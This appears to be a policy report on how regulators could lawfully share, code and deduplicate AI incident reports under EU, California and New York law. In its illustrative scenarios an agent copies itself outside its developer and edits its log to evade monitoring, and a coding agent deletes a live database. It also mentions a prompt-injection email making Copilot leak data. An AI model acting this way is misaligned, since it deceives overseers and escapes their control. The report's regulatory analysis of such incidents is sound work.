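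Incident reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which otherwise lets anyone request documents from a state agency, so only officials can pool the original filings. The exemption does not itself forbid the Office to share a report with another authority. It also doesn't protect a copy held by a federal agency. The Freedom of Information Act would apply to that copy, and it has its own exception for confidential commercial information.

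### What New York can send

New York's list of recipients is much wider. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) lets the new office transmit reports to "other governmental entities at their discretion", taking account of factors such as the incident's severity, any continuing risk and the need to coordinate with other agencies. The office "may consider" risks to trade secrets and security, which California's officials must consider. It may also pass on summaries of internal risk assessments, and it must consider whether to refer material to the state's Attorney General.

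The RAISE Act does not define "governmental entities". California's Office of Emergency Services is clearly one, so New York could send its factory report there even if California could not send one back. The AI Office is also part of a public authority, and the clause does not limit the term to American bodies. A cautious lawyer might still doubt that a state legislature meant to authorise transfers abroad without mentioning them. The case for including the OECD is weakest, because it is an organisation of governments and not itself a government.

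New York exempts its reports from the state's Freedom of Information Law, and extends the exemption to any copy that the office sends to another governmental entity. But that protects the copy only from requests made under New York law. California's exemption covers reports "submitted to the Office of Emergency Services pursuant to this section". Read literally, that excludes a copy sent by New York, which would need some other exemption to stay confidential in California. New York could therefore share a report with California legally, and the developer could still have good reason to object.

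### From a national authority to Brussels and beyond

Article 73(11) of the EU AI Act requires national authorities to notify the Commission of an incident but not to send it the full report, so the Commission may know less than the authority that received the report. If the incident infringed fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the national bodies that protect those rights.

Some reports will never enter this chain because Article 73 limits the reporting duty to infringements of fundamental rights for AI medical devices and for high-risk systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. If an AI medical device kills a patient, the provider reports the death under medical-device law. A pool of AI Act reports would therefore understate deaths in healthcare, one of the fields where deaths are most likely.

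Article 78 sets the confidentiality rules for everyone who applies the Act, and Article 55 extends them to frontier developers' filings. Authorities must protect trade secrets, investigations, public and national security, and court or administrative proceedings. The preamble (European Commission, *Recital 167*) says the aim is "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities. Article 78 does not prevent authorities from exchanging information under their existing rights and duties, or from issuing warnings.

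Under Article 78(5), the Commission and the member states may exchange confidential information, where necessary, with the "regulatory authorities of third countries" (countries outside the EU) if they have concluded a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection. The exchange must also comply with international and trade agreements. A US federal agency could qualify. It is unclear whether a Californian emergency office could, because California is not a country and the office may not count as a regulator. The OECD does not fit the wording. The Commission's plan to align its incident reporting with the OECD's framework concerns categories and definitions, and gives the Commission no power to send the OECD confidential files.

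Deciding what is confidential may cause as much delay as the formal condition. A commentary on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that companies can invoke trade-secret protection under the Act with little evidence, and that the assertion alone often obstructs access. The commentary is about authorities trying to obtain material from companies, but an authority that wants to send material abroad could face the same objection and would have to settle it before relying on an arrangement under Article 78(5).

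### Who may send to whom

The table shows how these rules apply to a complete report. "Conditional" means the sender must first meet a condition or weigh stated risks, and "barred" means the clause allows sharing only with other recipients. Where the sender and recipient are the same jurisdiction, the cell covers transfers between bodies within it.

| Sender | To the EU | To California | To New York | To the US federal government | To another country | To the OECD |
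|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Allowed, Art. 73(11) | Unsettled, Art. 78(5) | Unsettled, Art. 78(5) | Conditional, Art. 78(5) | Conditional, Art. 78(5) | Barred if confidential, Art. 78(1) and (5) |
| California | Barred, § 22757.13(e)(1) | Conditional, § 22757.13(e) | Unsettled, § 22757.13(e)(1) | Conditional, § 22757.13(e) | Barred, § 22757.13(e)(1) | Barred, § 22757.13(e)(1) |
| New York | Unsettled, § 1422(5)(a) | Allowed, § 1422(5)(a) | Allowed, § 1422(5)(a) | Allowed, § 1422(5)(a) | Unsettled, § 1422(5)(a) | Unsettled, § 1422(5)(a) |
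| US federal government | Unsettled, no AI incident law | Unsettled, no AI incident law | Unsettled, no AI incident law | Unsettled, no AI incident law | Unsettled, no AI incident law | Unsettled, no AI incident law |
| Another country | Unsettled, depends on its law | Unsettled, depends on its law | Unsettled, depends on its law | Unsettled, depends on its law | Unsettled, depends on its law | Unsettled, depends on its law |
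| OECD | Allowed, public entries | Allowed, public entries | Allowed, public entries | Allowed, public entries | Allowed, public entries | Allowed, public entries |

The US federal government is the only outside recipient to which all three compulsory regimes could pass reports without first settling the meaning of an ambiguous phrase, but it isn't clear which agency would receive them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks, even though SB 53 protects certain employees who report such risks to one. Federal staff would also have to follow the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime to disclose confidential business information without legal authority.

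Many other countries would have little to offer in return. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) has 105 records on serious incident reporting, of which 27 describe a duty or recommendation to report and 78 confirm that no such rule exists. The United Kingdom has 44 provisions on AI governance and Australia has 45, but each has only two on incident reporting.

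None of these clauses binds the developer, which may send the same report to every authority. Regulators can also ask the developer for it. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to name a contact for inquiries from the office "or other governmental entities". According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the Commission can require a frontier developer to produce documents showing that it complies with Article 55, and can fine it for an incomplete or misleading answer. If California could lawfully mention to the AI Office that an incident had occurred, the AI Office could therefore ask the company about it without receiving a report from California.

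### When a federal filing replaces a state one

Both states may let developers follow a federal reporting standard that is "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" their own. Once a developer declares that it will follow the federal standard, a breach of that standard is also a breach of state law, so even voluntary federal guidance would become binding on that developer. The state must withdraw its approval if the standard no longer qualifies.

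New York's law requires a developer that uses the federal route to send the state's office a copy of each report when it files with the federal authorities. New York could therefore keep counting the same incidents after a developer switched, provided the federal standard covered the same events. California has no such rule, so it might not learn of incidents at all, and its annual summary would then omit them. California would also have the power to punish a developer for failing to report federally, but it might never learn of the failure.

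Federal filing could still help with pooling. If both states approved the same standard, one agency would receive every developer's report under a single definition and deadline, and nobody would have to match California and New York filings about the same event. California could ask the agency for copies, but SB 53 does not require a federal agency to provide them. The Office might not be able to solve this by adding a condition to the approving regulation, since it can choose which standards to approve but cannot command a federal agency.

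Congress could take the choice away from the states. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would bar "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It is unclear how the word "new" would affect laws already in force. In November Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, called for a version that would let state laws stand if they are more protective than the federal rule. Someone would then have to decide whether California's 15-day deadline meets that test.

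An earlier draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, as GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported in June. There was still no comprehensive federal law as of 2 December, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government. For pooling, the important detail in any such law would be a duty to send the states copies of reports, as New York already requires. If a federal law ended state reporting without that duty, a single agency would be the only official American source of compulsory reports.

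### What can travel when the report cannot

A regulator that cannot send a report may be able to send information from it. The American clauses apply to "reports" and don't mention extracts. Both states may put "anonymized and aggregated information" in their annual summaries, so sharing a count is fairly safe legally, but sharing a record of a single incident is more doubtful. Article 78 of the AI Act protects information and data, so its duty of confidentiality also covers extracts from a report. There are also so few developers that a small count can identify a company.

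The least drastic reduction is to send coded fields, such as the month, the type of harm, whether the model was in internal use, and the suspected cause, without the narrative. An analyst can still sort and cross-tabulate these records, but loses any detail the coding scheme did not anticipate. If the factory agent escaped through a flaw in a software tool that several developers use, and the scheme has only a category for "security failure", the record will look like dozens of unrelated ones. Without the text, the analyst cannot recode the record and has less to go on when judging whether two records describe the same event.

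Counts lose much more information. Suppose California reports three incidents in a year and New York reports four. There could have been anywhere from four to seven separate events, depending on how many incidents both states counted, and the totals alone cannot narrow this range. Counts also don't show how often characteristics occur together. If California reports five incidents, three involving internal use and three involving deception by the model, the number involving both could be one, two or three. A regulator worried about deceptive models inside companies would need that number.

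The third option is to leave the reports where they are and send the question to whoever holds them. The US Food and Drug Administration does this in Sentinel, its system for monitoring the safety of medicines. Insurers and health systems keep their own patients' records in a common format. A coordinating centre writes one program and sends it to all of them. Each runs the program on its own records, checks the output and returns mostly summary results, which the centre combines.

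AI regulators could do the same if they first agreed on a common format. The AI Office might ask how many incidents since January involved an agent that reached the internet through a package service during internal use. If California, New York and the AI Office each found one, their officials would have reason to talk, even though none had seen another's file. A query can combine any of the coded characteristics, unlike a fixed set of counts, and regulators can send a new query when a new concern arises.

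The three matches might still be one event reported three times, because a query that runs separately on each collection cannot compare records across them unless the records share an identifier. The query also could not produce rates, which are what make Sentinel most useful. The FDA can calculate rates because Sentinel's records show which patients received a drug as well as which fell ill. Incident reports include only failures, and no regulator's file shows how often AI systems were used without one.

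Sentinel is also much larger, covering millions of patients, so a summary table rarely identifies one person. A regulator with five reports could identify a single company by answering a series of harmless-looking questions. If it said there were five incidents in total and four at developers with revenue above $500 million, anyone could work out that the fifth was at a smaller developer, and there may be only one or two of those. Regulators would have to track their past answers and refuse some later questions, including some that a safety investigator would have good reason to ask.

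A sensible arrangement might use all of these forms. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) proposes three tiers for government AI safety institutes: information to share by default, information to assess case by case, and information that requires a relationship of strong trust. On that model, regulators could share broad counts routinely, decide each time whether to share coded records, and send full narratives only to authorities with a confidentiality arrangement. In the factory case, Brussels would learn from a count that California had a similar report and from a coded record whether the suspected cause was the same, but it would need the narrative to learn how the agent got out.

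## Coding reports from different sources in one scheme

Officials who have lawfully exchanged incident records still have to make them comparable. They do this by coding each report with standard labels, such as a type of harm or a suspected cause, so that analysts can sort and count reports by different authors. If reports already have labels from another scheme, a crosswalk (a table that translates one scheme's categories into another's) can save analysts from rereading them. Neither method can supply facts that a reporter left out, so the first step is to check what each source records.

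### What each source records

The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act requires each incident filing to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short statement, and whether the incident involved internal use. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the same four items in almost identical words, so the two states could merge their filings without mapping one set of fields to the other.

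Only the date and the yes-or-no answer about internal use are easy to compare by computer. Neither law requires the developer to list the model's name, the type of harm, the cause or the remedy separately, though a careful developer may cover them in its statement. Members of the public may also report, but they will rarely know whether a model was in internal use.

European filings should contain more about causes. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) note in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that the third draft of the EU's code of practice called for the "chain of events" leading to an incident and a "root cause analysis". They add that the EU had not explained how to conduct the analysis or what information to base it on, so two developers could analyse the same failure differently.

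The OECD's common reporting framework is far more detailed than the state forms. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, collected 88 possible criteria from four existing schemes and kept 29. Ten of the 29 appeared in at least three of the four schemes, and the other 19 fill gaps. Seven are mandatory:

- title
- description of the incident
- how the AI system is related to the incident
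- information about the submitter
- supporting material
- severity
- type of harm

In the OECD framework, the date, the country, the system's name and version, and the organisation behind it are optional, so a complete report could lack the date, which both states require. This makes sense for a framework meant to let anyone report, including a victim who doesn't know who built the system. It suits frontier developers less well, because a developer normally knows which of its models failed. However, Perset and colleagues allow authorities to make more of the criteria mandatory.

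The AI Incident Database uses a simpler record. Each entry has a title, a description, the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties, and links to news articles and other source documents. More detailed labels come from separate classification schemes.

### What the main schemes classify

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) divides schemes for coding incident reports into those that classify the harm and those that classify the cause.

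The AI Harm Framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, belongs to the first group. Its coders separate tangible harm, which must involve observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm. They also separate harm that has occurred from harm that may still occur, and choose a category such as physical health, financial loss or human rights. The version in the AI Incident Database has 70 fields.

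The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy has 18 fields and is mainly about causes. A coder records the system's purpose (such as face recognition), the technology it used (such as a transformer neural network) and the technical fault that caused the failure (such as training data that did not match real use). Each label is marked "known" or "potential", depending on how strong the evidence is.

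The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks from AI, has two taxonomies. Its causal taxonomy covers who or what caused an event, whether it was intentional, and when it happened. Its domain taxonomy sorts events by subject into seven domains and 24 subdomains. MIT's AI Incident Tracker applies both taxonomies to entries from the AI Incident Database.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) introduces the SORT framework, which helps analysts define what to count. Each question combines a subject, an opportunity for harm, a risk event and a timeframe: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" A regulator might ask, "Among frontier models that developers use internally with internet access, how many copy themselves outside the company per year?" An analyst then marks each record as a full match, a partial match or no match.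 If partial matches greatly outnumber full ones, the question is probably too narrow.

None of these was designed around AI agents, which can act through software tools without a person approving each step. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) fills this gap with 487 records, coded for how much autonomy the agent had, which tools it could use, what set the event off and whether a safeguard failed. Coders also choose one of four causal roles: the agent acted, the AI was the target, a person acted on the AI's output, or someone merely elicited the behaviour.

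The registry also separates realised harm from demonstrated capability. In July 2025 a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database, which counts as realised harm. Researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, but this counts only as demonstrated capability because nobody documented harm to a customer.

Causes are the hardest part to code because an incident often has several. Ezell and colleagues distinguish system factors such as training data, contextual factors such as the tools available to the agent, and cognitive errors such as misunderstanding a request. If an agent leaks data after reading a malicious web page, weak filtering of its inputs is a system factor and the page is a contextual one. To tell these causes apart, investigators need activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools,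 but the state forms request none of these.

### Building a small crosswalk

Before analysts can merge state filings with records coded under the OECD framework, they have to agree on what one row represents. A state filing describes one incident, but Mengesha and colleagues found that some entries in the AI Incident Database covered a single harm and others covered hundreds. Kumar and colleagues use one record for a whole campaign.

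The analysts then look for the OECD equivalent of each item on the state form. The date maps one-to-one to the date of first known occurrence, and the plain statement matches the description. The OECD framework has no field for internal use. It records how widely a system was deployed, from a pilot project to use across several countries, but not whether only its developer was using it, so the analysts must drop the answer or add a field.

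The reasons for filing are harder to translate because they refer to the four legal grounds for a critical safety incident. The table illustrates one possible translation and is not an official crosswalk.

| Ground in the state filing | OECD type of harm | OECD severity |
|---|---|---|
| Access to, alteration of or theft of model weights, with death or injury | Physical | Incident, serious incident or disaster |
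| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Physical, economic/property, or both | Serious incident or disaster |
| Loss of control, with death or injury | Physical | Incident, serious incident or disaster |
| Deception of the developer | No match | Hazard or serious hazard, unless harm followed |

The reporting ground for harm from a catastrophic risk matches more than one OECD type of harm, because it covers both mass casualties and damage above $1 billion. Deception matches none. Theft of weights and loss of control both match the same single type, so an analyst who kept only the OECD label could no longer tell them apart.

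Conversely, psychological, reputational and environmental harm have no corresponding ground in the state laws, so California's reports will contain almost nothing about them, however often they occur. A merged dataset should mark these cells "outside the scope of the form", because a zero would suggest that someone had looked for these harms and found none. Kumar and colleagues did this when they mapped their records to a list of agent risks from OWASP, a software security organisation. They gave at least one code to 451 records and marked the other 36 as out of scope.

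A merged field can keep only the distinctions that every source supports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15 OECD-coded records consist of six hazards, three serious hazards, four incidents and two serious incidents. Five state filings show only that three events caused no harm and two did. The merged data has 12 events without harm and eight with it, but analysts can count serious hazards only among the 15 OECD-coded records. Type of harm loses more detail, because analysts must either combine "physical" with "economic/property" in every record or mark some filings as unknown.

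An official who has the full narrative can avoid much of this loss by reading it and applying the finer labels directly. If confidentiality law prevents regulators from sharing narratives, each regulator would have to code its own reports and share the labels. It should keep the original legal ground beside each new label so that later analysts can correct mistakes.

### Classifying an escape that injured nobody

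In an invented example, a frontier developer uses an agent internally to maintain its software. Without permission, the agent copies itself to a rented server outside the company and edits its activity log so that the monitoring system does not detect the copy. An engineer finds and deletes the copy two days later. Nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged.

| Scheme | Likely classification | Main doubt |
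|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | Deception of the developer | Whether catastrophic risk materially increased; if not, no report is due |
| AI Act | Not a serious incident | None, since no harm occurred |
| OECD framework | Hazard or serious hazard | Type of harm is mandatory, but there was none |
| CSET | Harm that may yet occur | Which harm to record |
| GMF | Goal and method known, failure cause potential | Why the agent copied itself |
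| MIT causal taxonomy | Caused by the AI | Whether it was intentional, and whether internal use counts as deployment |
| Agent Incident Registry | Agent acted, safety failure, no realised harm | Whether a public source exists, which the registry requires |

Most people would call this event a loss of control, but the state laws reserve that ground for events that cause death or injury. If the developer files at all, it will cite deception, so an official who searches the filings under the loss-of-control ground will not find the event. The OECD framework, by contrast, requires coders to enter a type of harm, so one might choose critical infrastructure as the most plausible consequence and another might choose "other".

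The timing label also depends on how deployment is defined. California's law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so under that law the escape happened before deployment. A coder who thinks a model is deployed once its developer starts using it would label the escape as after deployment.

Accidents that cause no harm rarely appear in public records. Of the 92 accidents in the Agent Incident Registry that involved no attacker, 87 caused realised harm and five did not. Developers have little reason to publicise an escape that hurt nobody, so confidential filings could add many such cases, though in the states they would do so only under the deception ground.

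### How often coders agree

Two people who code the same report may choose different labels. Their consistency is usually measured with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If *p* is the share of records on which the coders agree and *e* is the share on which they would agree by chance, kappa is (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

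The table gives invented numbers for two coders who each read 40 pooled reports and decide whether the agent escaped its developer's control. Escapes are common in one pool and rare in the other.

| | Escapes common | Escapes rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders say yes | 12 | 1 |
| Both coders say no | 20 | 35 |
| Coders disagree (half each way) | 8 | 4 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 52% | 86% |
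| Kappa | 0.58 | 0.28 |

In the first pool each coder says yes to 16 of the 40 reports, or 40%. By chance they would both say yes 16% of the time and both say no 36% of the time, so chance agreement is 52%. In the second pool the coders agree more often but kappa is lower, because two people who nearly always say no will usually agree whatever they are reading. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) describes the same effect in three language models that labelled the same answers. The models often agreed on a category that almost never applied, but their kappa was low. The paper cites a kappa of 0.60 as a common minimum for strong agreement and notes that many texts recommend 0.80.

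The best coding agreement for AI incidents comes from a narrow setting. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted 156 service failures into four causes, using a rulebook they had revised after a trial. They relabelled 31 of the incidents and agreed about 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.00). The engineers were coding the kind of technical failure they work with, which is much easier than inferring a cause from a news story.

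*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports perfect agreement between two coders, but on only 20 incidents. The second coder had also written a work that the paper cites. Two coders who disagree on one incident in ten on average would still agree on all 20 about 12% of the time.

Coders agree less on broader collections. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children, of which coders double-checked a random 150. Agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, was acceptable on categories of harm but only moderate on how the system had failed. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) found the most disagreement in the harm fields, but it had only three coders and five incidents, and two of the coders knew much less about harm classification than the third. The coders' sets of labels overlapped by an average of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, and ChatGPT's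 overlap with them was about 0.55.

Newer tests of language models are more encouraging. Mengesha and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku with three human coders on injuries from self-driving vehicles and with four on harmful chatbot conversations. The model's average kappa with the humans on whether an incident fully matched the question was 0.69 for vehicles and 0.81 for chatbots, compared with 0.56 and 0.68 among the humans. The model did worse on whether the vehicle incidents contained the right kind of harm, scoring 0.51 against the humans' 0.80. The study ran only one model once, and Mengesha and colleagues suspect that one coder may have seen some of the model's labels.

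Kumar and colleagues had a second person check all 487 of their records, but they don't report an agreement figure. The second person could see the first coder's labels, so agreement would have been weak evidence that the coding was reliable.

Even a small error rate can distort counts of rare events. If two of 40 reports describe real escapes and a coder wrongly labels 5% of the other 38 as escapes, about half of the reports labelled as escapes will be wrong. Regulators could have a second person code only the reports placed in rare and serious categories.

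A language model could be a cheap first or second coder, but a regulator that used a commercial model might send one developer's confidential filing to a rival's servers. The regulator could avoid this by running an open model on its own computers, but it would have to measure that model's agreement with human coders separately.

### One compulsory scheme or a small shared core

The case for one compulsory scheme is strongest before reporting begins. Perset and colleagues warn that aligning national systems afterwards would be costly and inefficient. There is still some time because several reporting duties have yet to begin, although California's and the EU's duties for frontier developers already apply. With a single scheme, each category would mean the same to every regulator, so nobody would have to translate between them.

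Sidhu and colleagues weaken this case by distinguishing legal definitions from taxonomies. Conflicting legal definitions cause friction because they determine who must report, but several taxonomies can coexist because they answer different questions. An emergency official may want to know whether a danger is continuing, while a researcher wants to know its cause. A scheme can also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues note that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a list of methods written before transformers, the design behind current language models.

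Schemes based on experts' expectations may also fit incidents badly. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared an expert ranking of security risks with a ranking based on incidents. The weighted kappa was 0.20 (90% interval −0.16 to 0.57), so chance could explain the agreement. Prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model, ranked first among experts but twelfth in the incident data. It may be under-reported, so the experts could still be right, but the mismatch is a reason for regulators not to rely only on the experts' categories.

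Leaving everything optional also leaves gaps in the coding. The AI Incident Database hosts the CSET, GMF and MIT taxonomies, but nobody has applied any of them to every entry. An analyst who wants to compare causes across the whole collection therefore has to code the remaining entries first.

A small set of compulsory fields, with optional schemes added as needed, is the better compromise. The OECD's seven mandatory criteria are a poor basis for coding frontier developers' filings because they omit the date, the developer and the model. A more useful set would include those three, plus whether the model was in internal use, whether harm occurred and of what type, whether the AI acted or was the target, and the suspected cause. Regulators could then add CSET's fields for harm or the Agent Incident Registry's fields for agents when a case justified the extra work.

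The cause field would need GMF's distinction between known and potential causes, plus an option for "not yet known". Developers will often have to file before they know the cause, and without that option a compulsory field would encourage guesses. When the regulators revised the core, they could code a year of reports under both versions to show how much of any jump in the figures came from the new categories.

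## Finding the same event filed in several places

After officials code their reports in one scheme, they still have to work out which records describe the same event. One leftover duplicate can distort a statistical test on a few dozen reports, and merging records that only look alike removes real incidents from the data.

### What to count

Records can resemble each other for four different reasons, and the right count depends on the reason.

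| Situation | What to count | What else to keep |
|---|---|---|
| A developer files one event with several regulators | One event | Every filing, linked to the event |
| A developer updates one filing | One event, using the latest version | Earlier versions and their dates |
| Several news stories cover one event | One event | The stories, as sources |
| One fault causes several distinct events | Each event | A label for the shared fault |

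Suppose a flaw in a shared software tool lets agents escape at two developers. The first developer files with California, New York and the AI Office, and later updates its New York filing. The second files only with New York. Journalists publish ten stories about the escapes. A database that combined these records without matching them would hold 15 entries for two events and one fault. Regulators need the event count to know how often something went wrong, and the fault count to know how many things need repair.

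Several companies may also report the same event. Auto Innovators (2021), a US car industry group, complained that a single crash involving driver-assistance software could lead to four reports, one from the carmaker and one each from the suppliers of the car's camera, radar and processors. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, no longer requires several companies to report the same crash unless they hold different information. That exception would suit AI too, where a system's provider and the developer of its underlying model may both report one failure. Regulators should keep both reports but count them as one event.

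It is harder to decide whether something is one long event or several short ones. Sidhu and colleagues list as open problems when an incident begins and ends, and whether repeats of one failure count once or many times. If an agent escapes on Monday, its developer shuts it down, and it escapes through the same gap on Thursday, regulators could reasonably count one event or two. They could count a new event whenever the developer had regained control in between. Using the same rule everywhere matters more than which rule they choose, because two regulators with different rules would publish different totals for the same events.

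When one fault causes several events, drug-safety reporting already has a way to link the records without merging them. The guide to electronic reports from ICH (2013), the body that harmonises drug regulators' technical standards, includes a field for the number of another report that should be evaluated with the current one. The sender has to explain the connection.

### Estimating the chance of a match

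When records share no identifying number, analysts can use record linkage, which uses the details two records share to estimate how likely they are to describe the same thing. Most versions build on a method that Fellegi and Sunter published in 1969. *Probabilistic record linkage* (Sayers, Ben-Shlomo and colleagues, 2015) explains that method step by step.

For each detail, the analyst needs the probability that two records agree on it when they describe the same event, and the probability that they agree by coincidence when they describe different events. The first is below 1 because people make mistakes and describe things differently. Agreement multiplies the odds of a match by the likelihood ratio, which is the first probability divided by the second. Disagreement multiplies the odds by the ratio of one minus the first probability to one minus the second.

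The table gives invented figures for comparing California's filings with New York's.

| Detail | Agrees, same event | Agrees, different events | Factor if it agrees | Factor if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.95 | 0.20 | 4.75 | 0.06 |
| Date within a week | 0.80 | 0.05 | 16 | 0.21 |
| Incident type | 0.70 | 0.25 | 2.8 | 0.40 |

The coincidence figures are about right if the five developers file equally often, incidents are spread evenly through the year, and the four incident types are equally common.

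The analyst also needs the prior odds, which are the odds that two filings match before any details are compared. Suppose California holds 12 filings and New York 17, and the analyst expects four events to appear in both. Of the 12 × 17 = 204 possible pairs, four would be matches and 200 would not, so the prior odds are 1 to 50. If all three details agree, the odds become 4.75 × 16 × 2.8 ÷ 50, or about 4.3 to 1, a probability of about 81%. If only the incident type differs, the probability is about 38%, and if only the developer differs, it is about 5%.

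Software usually adds logarithms instead of multiplying, as MoJ Analytical Services, a data team at the UK's Ministry of Justice, explains in its documentation. In base 2, the example becomes 2.2 + 4.0 + 1.5 − 5.6 = 2.1, and each extra point doubles the odds.

The analyst then decides to link the pair, possibly link it, or not link it, as the review *(Almost) all of entity resolution* describes. Someone has to check the possible links by hand. The best procedure sends as few pairs as possible to this manual check while keeping false matches and missed matches within limits chosen in advance. A pair at 81% probably needs to be checked by hand.

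Averages can mislead when a few companies file most of the reports. If one developer accounts for half of the filings in each state, two unrelated records will often name it, so agreement on its name multiplies the odds of a match by only 0.95 ÷ 0.5 = 1.9. For a developer that accounts for one filing in 20, the factor is 19. When the other two details also agree, the probability of a match is about 63% for the large developer and 94% for the small one.

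The method also assumes that, among matching records and among non-matching ones, agreement on one detail doesn't affect the chance of agreement on another. Sayers and colleagues point out that this is often false, since two people with the same postcode are likely to share a street. It would be false for incident reports too. If one developer mostly reports deception by its models, agreement on both developer and incident type is weaker evidence of a match than the multiplication implies.

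### What removing the name costs

If regulators remove the developer's name before sharing reports, the analyst in the example loses the factor of 4.75. The odds that a pair agreeing on date and type is a match are then 16 × 2.8 ÷ 50, so the probability of a match falls from 81% to about 47%. With the name, the 204 pairs would contain on average about 2.1 true matches and 0.5 false ones that agree on all three details. Without it, about 2.2 true matches and 2.5 false ones would agree on the remaining two.

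A less precise date lowers the match probability further. NHTSA publishes the month and year of each crash but not the day, and withholds the last six digits of the vehicle's identification number. If the two states shared only the month, unrelated events would have the same month about one time in 12. Even if true matches still agreed 80% of the time, the match probability without a name would drop to about 35%.

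Drug regulators already have to find duplicate reports. VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects, receives anonymised reports from national centres. In *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*, Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2026) tested matching software on pairs of reports that national regulators had confirmed as duplicates. Some of the anonymised pairs contained too little information for even a human reader to recognise them as duplicates. An earlier version of the software also compared patients' initials, which VigiBase no longer has.

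Regulators should therefore look for duplicates before removing names. Where they can't legally share names, each regulator could replace them with codes generated from a shared secret key, so that a developer has the same code everywhere and the factor of 4.75 still applies. The key has to be secret because there are so few frontier developers that an outsider who knew the formula could otherwise generate a code for every name and look for matches. Even with a secret key, using the same code for all of a company's incidents would make the company easier to identify.

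### How incident monitors group news stories

The OECD's monitor finds duplicates among thousands of news stories with little human help. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service first clusters articles that cover the same event, and language models decide which clusters describe an incident or a hazard. The system then compares the summary of each new entry with those already in the monitor, picks the ten most similar, and asks a language model whether any of them belong together.

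The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". This could easily have happened with the Hugging Face breach, because the facts came out in stages over about six weeks. Only the similarity check could have kept the later stories from becoming separate entries.

Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 entries for 2025 and eight for 2024. After they removed duplicates and composite stories, which discuss a general problem rather than a particular event, three cases remained for 2025 and one for 2024. Raw entries rose almost tenfold and cases threefold, but these numbers are too small to support a trend. Lawsuits are one reason for the extra entries, because they bring a death back into the news months or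 years later.

Volunteer-run databases rely on editors to group reports of the same event. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) tested whether software could help the editors of the AI Incident Database, using 3,805 reports that editors had already assigned to 815 incidents. They trained language models to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts have similar numbers, and ranked the incidents by their similarity to each new report. On 475 reports held back for testing, the best model put the correct incident among its top three 98.2% of the time, compared with 58.4% for a standard keyword search.

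The model's score fell to 77.2% when it was given only titles. But short descriptions did slightly better than long ones, so the shortness of the statements that the American laws require isn't necessarily an obstacle.

The 98.2% overstates how well such a tool would detect duplicates. Every report in the test belonged to an incident already in the database, so the model never had to recognise a new one, and it would have offered three candidates even for an unrecorded event. Russo and colleagues also appear to have divided the data by report, so the model may have trained on other stories about the same incidents. News stories also usually name the company and product, which shared filings might not. The tool is best used to give an editor a shortlist.

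### What false merges do

VigiBase held 44 million reports from 160 countries in January 2026, so it is the best place to see what matching software does at scale. Its duplicates come from updates that nobody linked to the first report, from a doctor and a patient reporting the same reaction, and from several organisations filing reports on the same journal article. Its older software, vigiMatch2017, adds up weights much as in the example above, and a match on a rare drug counts for more than one on a common drug such as paracetamol. The new version learns its weights from known duplicates, reads dates in the free text and uses each country's reporting patterns.

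Barrett and colleagues had a doctor check 100 of the report pairs that each version of the software had flagged. For drugs, 54 of the new version's pairs were real duplicates, compared with 41 of the old version's. For vaccines, 92 of the new version's pairs were real duplicates. The new version found between 40% and 86% of known drug duplicates, depending on the test set, while the old version found between 24% and 53%.

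The old version worked worst where reporting differed from the global pattern. In one African country with 19,042 reports, removing the duplicates it flagged would have left 13,363. The doctor checked 15 of the flagged pairs and found no real duplicates. Although the sample was small, the software was clearly discarding many genuine cases, because it counted matching details as strong evidence of duplication even though such matches were common in that country. The new version would have left 18,756 reports, and six of the 15 pairs sampled from its results were real duplicates.

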